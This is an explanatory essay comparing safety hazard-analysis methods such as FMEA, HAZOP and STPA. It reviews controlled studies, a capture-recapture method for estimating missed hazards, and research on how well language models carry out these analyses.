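Safety engineers use several methods to find hazards, including fault tree analysis, and each involves working through a system in a different way. Researchers have compared some of these methods by applying them to the same systems. The analysts in these comparisons had to think of the hazards themselves, as an agent would, rather than search an existing tree.

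### Three ways through a system

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst divides a system into components, lists the ways each one can fail and traces the effects. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) explains that an effect on one level becomes a failure on the next level up. In the disk-space example, a missing input file makes the nightly script fail, which makes the sales report omit a region. Because the analyst considers one failure at a time, FMEA can miss harm that requires two failures, such as losing both the invoices and their version history.

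In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team divides an industrial process into sections and applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse" to each one. "More pressure", for example, is a deviation from the design. The team looks for its causes, works out its consequences and reviews the safeguards before moving on to the next deviation. If a team applied "less" to the flow of data into the sales report, it would identify the missing input file as a cause and the manager ordering too little stock as a consequence.

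*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) begins with losses, such as the user losing the invoices for good. The analyst draws a diagram of which parts of the system control which others, then considers every command, or control action. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations that could cause a hazard:

- Nobody gives the command.
- Someone gives the command, but it is unsafe.
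- The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon.

For the deletion, the list might include deleting the only copy of the invoices and deleting the directory before a backup has finished. The analyst lists these unsafe control actions before looking for their causes.

| Method | Direction | What the analyst lists | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
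| FMEA | Forward from a failure to its effects | Failures of each component | One component at a time |
| HAZOP | From a deviation back to its causes and forward to its consequences | Deviations in each section of the process | One deviation at a time, then the next section |
| STPA | Backward from losses | Unsafe control actions | All unsafe control actions, then their causes |

STPA is the closest of these to breadth-first search. HAZOP is more like depth-first search, because the team follows each deviation through to its consequences before starting another.

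### Twenty-one students, nine reports

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: the controller for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

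The groups had to write safety requirements for the software. For the train, one might be that the doors stay closed while it is moving. The researchers counted the requirements and the different types of requirement, such as those about a missing input or a wrong output. The table gives the averages, with the first two columns as shares of what all three methods produced:

| Method | Requirements | Types of requirement | Minutes |
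|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 |

STPA took the longest but produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. All three differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant (*p* = 0.001 for STPA against fault trees, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA and 0.044 for FMEA against fault trees).

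The evidence is weaker than it appears, because each group wrote one joint report per task, so there were only three reports for each method. With so few, a true difference between two methods would have to be nearly three standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The *p*-values also match those from tests that don't correct for comparing three pairs of methods. The simplest correction multiplies each *p*-value by three, which leaves only the one for the difference between STPA and fault trees below 0.05. STPA's lead over FMEA in types of requirement could easily be due to chance.

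It is also unclear how complete the lists were, because the researchers did not check the requirements against a known set of hazards. The averages for requirements add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again for each method that produced it. If so, that column only compares the lengths of the lists. The researchers also based part of their classification of types on a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and this may have favored her method.

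### Hazards that only one method found

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They wanted an independent test, because the previous comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA were by people who had invented STPA or helped to develop it. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, had also called for more independent experience with STPA.

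One researcher had already applied STPA to the system. Another, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA using the same documents and took about as long. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Together, the lists contained 30 different hazards, of which 11 were on both, 11 came only from STPA and 8 came only from FMEA. (The paper's text gives 13 shared hazards and 9 from STPA alone, but two of the STPA hazards each match two from FMEA.)

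Three of the hazards found only with STPA involved the car braking unnecessarily, and the researcher found them by considering what would happen if a signal arrived too early. The hazards found only with FMEA included failures in switching between manual and automatic braking, a slow operating system and an attacker posing as a measuring device. The FMEA researcher had listed the operating system and the system's security boundary as components, but none of the 14 commands analyzed with STPA involved either. These differences come from the prompts and what each researcher listed, so changing the order alone would probably not have removed them.

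Some of the differences may also come from how the researchers matched the lists. One FMEA hazard was a faulty radar and camera, and one STPA hazard was wrong input from the object detection system, which a faulty radar or camera could cause. The researchers counted these as different hazards, although they seem nearly the same.

Because only one person used each method, the study also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. The researcher who used FMEA had 20 years of industry experience, while the one who used STPA had about five years of research experience.

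### Three industrial plants

MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares HAZOP with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). Before a PFFM meeting, an engineer follows the flow through the plant, imagines each component failing or an operator making a mistake, and writes down these causes. The team then goes through them in the same order and works out the consequences. A HAZOP team instead starts from a deviation, such as high pressure, and tries to think of possible causes.

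| Plant | Causes listed with HAZOP | Causes listed with PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-oil facility (without duplicates) | 58 | 93 |
| Natural gas well (without duplicates) | 67 | 119 |
| Coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil | 688 | 1,470 |

MacGregor has an interest in the result, because MacGregor heads an engineering firm, leads such reviews and has published articles on PFFM since 2004. The comparison is also uneven for the first two plants, where no PFFM meeting took place and MacGregor compared causes written down in advance with those a HAZOP team had thought of in a meeting.

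The coking unit is a better test because a team carried out a full review with each method. After MacGregor removed the causes that both reviews had listed, 1,024 remained from PFFM and 95 from HAZOP. However, the extra HAZOP causes led to about 28 recommendations per 100 causes and the extra PFFM causes to about 11, so HAZOP may have missed fewer important hazards than the number of causes suggests. PFFM took an estimated 10.1 days of meetings, compared with 12 for HAZOP on the same equipment, but this leaves out the time needed to prepare the list.

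The HAZOP teams often missed events that affect many components at once. Two of the three teams never considered a fire. The teams also assumed they had covered power failures by considering each pump separately, although a power failure can stop several pumps together. PFFM includes a standard set of such events, and a HAZOP team with the same checklist might have found them too. But the HAZOP team at the heavy-oil facility listed five causes that the engineer could not have found in the drawings, such as special maintenance problems.

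The order in which a team reviews a plant's sections may also matter. At the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 96% and 115% as many causes as PFFM in the first two sections, but only 39% and 20% as many in the last two. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or running out of time. At the gas well, however, the ratio rose from 46% in the first section to 90% in the last. If teams get tired while working through one section at a time, the last sections will get the least attention, much as depth-first search with a small budget explores the last branches least.

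### Estimating how many hazards both lists missed

Nobody knows how many hazards these systems have, so even the longer list could miss most of them. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, estimate the total with a method that biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch some animals, tag them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have tags. For hazards, two teams make separate lists, and the hazards on the first list count as tagged. The estimated total is

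*N* = *N*₁*N*₂ / *N*₁₂,

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *N*₁₂ is the number of hazards on both.

Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 30, with 15 in common. The first team found half of the second team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards, which makes the total about 40. Together the lists contain 35 different hazards, which leaves about five that neither team found.

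Caseley and colleagues studied a British defence project in which two companies competing for a contract each listed the hazards of their own design for the same equipment. An independent auditor matched the lists halfway through the project, and a second auditor did so at the end without seeing the earlier results.

| Stage | Company 1 | Company 2 | On both lists | Different hazards | Estimated total |
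|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, each company had found more than 85% of the estimated total. Part of the improvement could be because the second auditor matched hazards more generously. The designs also differed, so some hazards may have applied to only one of them. Still, the hazards that only one company listed included ordinary ones such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

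The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second. This assumption is often wrong, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 hazards. Two teams both find the 20 easy ones, and each has a 20% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each team lists 26 hazards and they share about 21, so the estimated total is about 32 instead of 50.

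For the collision-avoidance system, the formula gives a total of 38 hazards, so FMEA and STPA together missed about eight. This total is based on 19 FMEA hazards, counting those that match the same STPA hazard as one. If the researchers had also matched the faulty radar and camera, the estimate would fall to about 35. The estimate could be too low because both methods tend to find the easy hazards, or too high because methods that look for different kinds of hazard may overlap less than they would by chance.

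Researchers can also check hazard analyses against accident records. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of Suokas's case studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. But accident records can also be incomplete, since some hazards may never cause an accident during a system's life.

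A developer could use the same formula on two lists of an agent's side effects. But if one language model wrote both lists, it would probably miss many of the same hazards in both, and the estimate would be too low.

### Language models as analysts

Researchers have begun using language models to carry out these methods, but there are few good measurements of how many expert-identified hazards the models find. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which includes a review of this research, notes that developers still test many such systems on limited examples.

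Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of Llama and Gemini) a diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and had them produce entire HAZOP worksheets. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The similarity score is therefore a poor guide to how many of the experts' hazards the models found. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards and suggested few other kinds.

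Newer systems can do a HAZOP as part of a larger engineering job. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents designing an ammonia plant produced a study with 67 deviations and 72 scenarios. That is only about one scenario per deviation, although a deviation such as high pressure can have many causes. No HAZOP team had reviewed the study, so it is unclear how many hazards the agents missed.

Language models can also add to a list that experts have made. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied a program that plans radiotherapy. Experts had previously found 290 possible failures. Team members then used four models to look for more, and got 190 suggestions. After the team removed duplicates and suggestions that were irrelevant or too vague, 79 new possible failures remained.

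The team rated each new failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. Only three failures scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in the earlier analysis. All three involved unclear responsibility, such as staff assuming that the software or a colleague had already checked a plan. The models' own scores averaged 110, compared with 36 for the experts' scores.

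Nair and colleagues left out failures that the experts already knew about, so the study doesn't show how many of those the models could have found. It also had no comparison group that looked for new failures without a model, so some of the 79 might have come up in any further session.

The benchmark in *SAFARI* gives a better idea of what models miss, though it uses a related method for cars. In all 3,000 cases, the car moves or accelerates when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed and nearby traffic vary. Given three solved examples, all nine models scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for explaining how the malfunction would lead to a dangerous event in that situation. They often left out details of the situation that mattered to the hazard.

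SafetyAnalyst's method of starting with the people affected may suit language models, but it doesn't supply the steps between an action and the harm. The models wrongly gave a hazard the lowest risk rating in 14.9% of cases, and having them write out their reasoning raised this to 41.0%.

The evidence on how well language models perform STPA is mixed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini did on their own. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* also found ChatGPT unreliable without human help, but suggests that it could outperform experts if people design the process carefully.

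### What the comparisons say about order

Two comparisons seem to support listing many items before investigating any of them in depth. The students produced the most requirements with STPA, in which they listed the unsafe control actions before looking for causes. The PFFM teams also had a list of causes before they discussed any consequences. But fault tree analysis also goes level by level, and it produced the fewest requirements in the student experiment. In the collision-avoidance study, STPA and FMEA produced lists of almost the same length.

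Fault trees could have done poorly because they work backward from one failure and cover only its causes, whereas an analyst using FMEA considers every component. Preparation could explain much of PFFM's lead, since an engineer had worked through the plant before the meeting. Training is less likely to explain STPA's lead among the students, because they had equal training in each method during the experiment, and the few with earlier knowledge had learned fault trees or FMEA.

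Analysts can also use the same method in different orders. An FMEA worksheet has a row for each failure, with columns for its causes and effects. An analyst can complete one row at a time, which is closer to depth-first search, or list every failure before filling in any effects, which is closer to breadth-first search. Both orders use the same components, prompts and direction.
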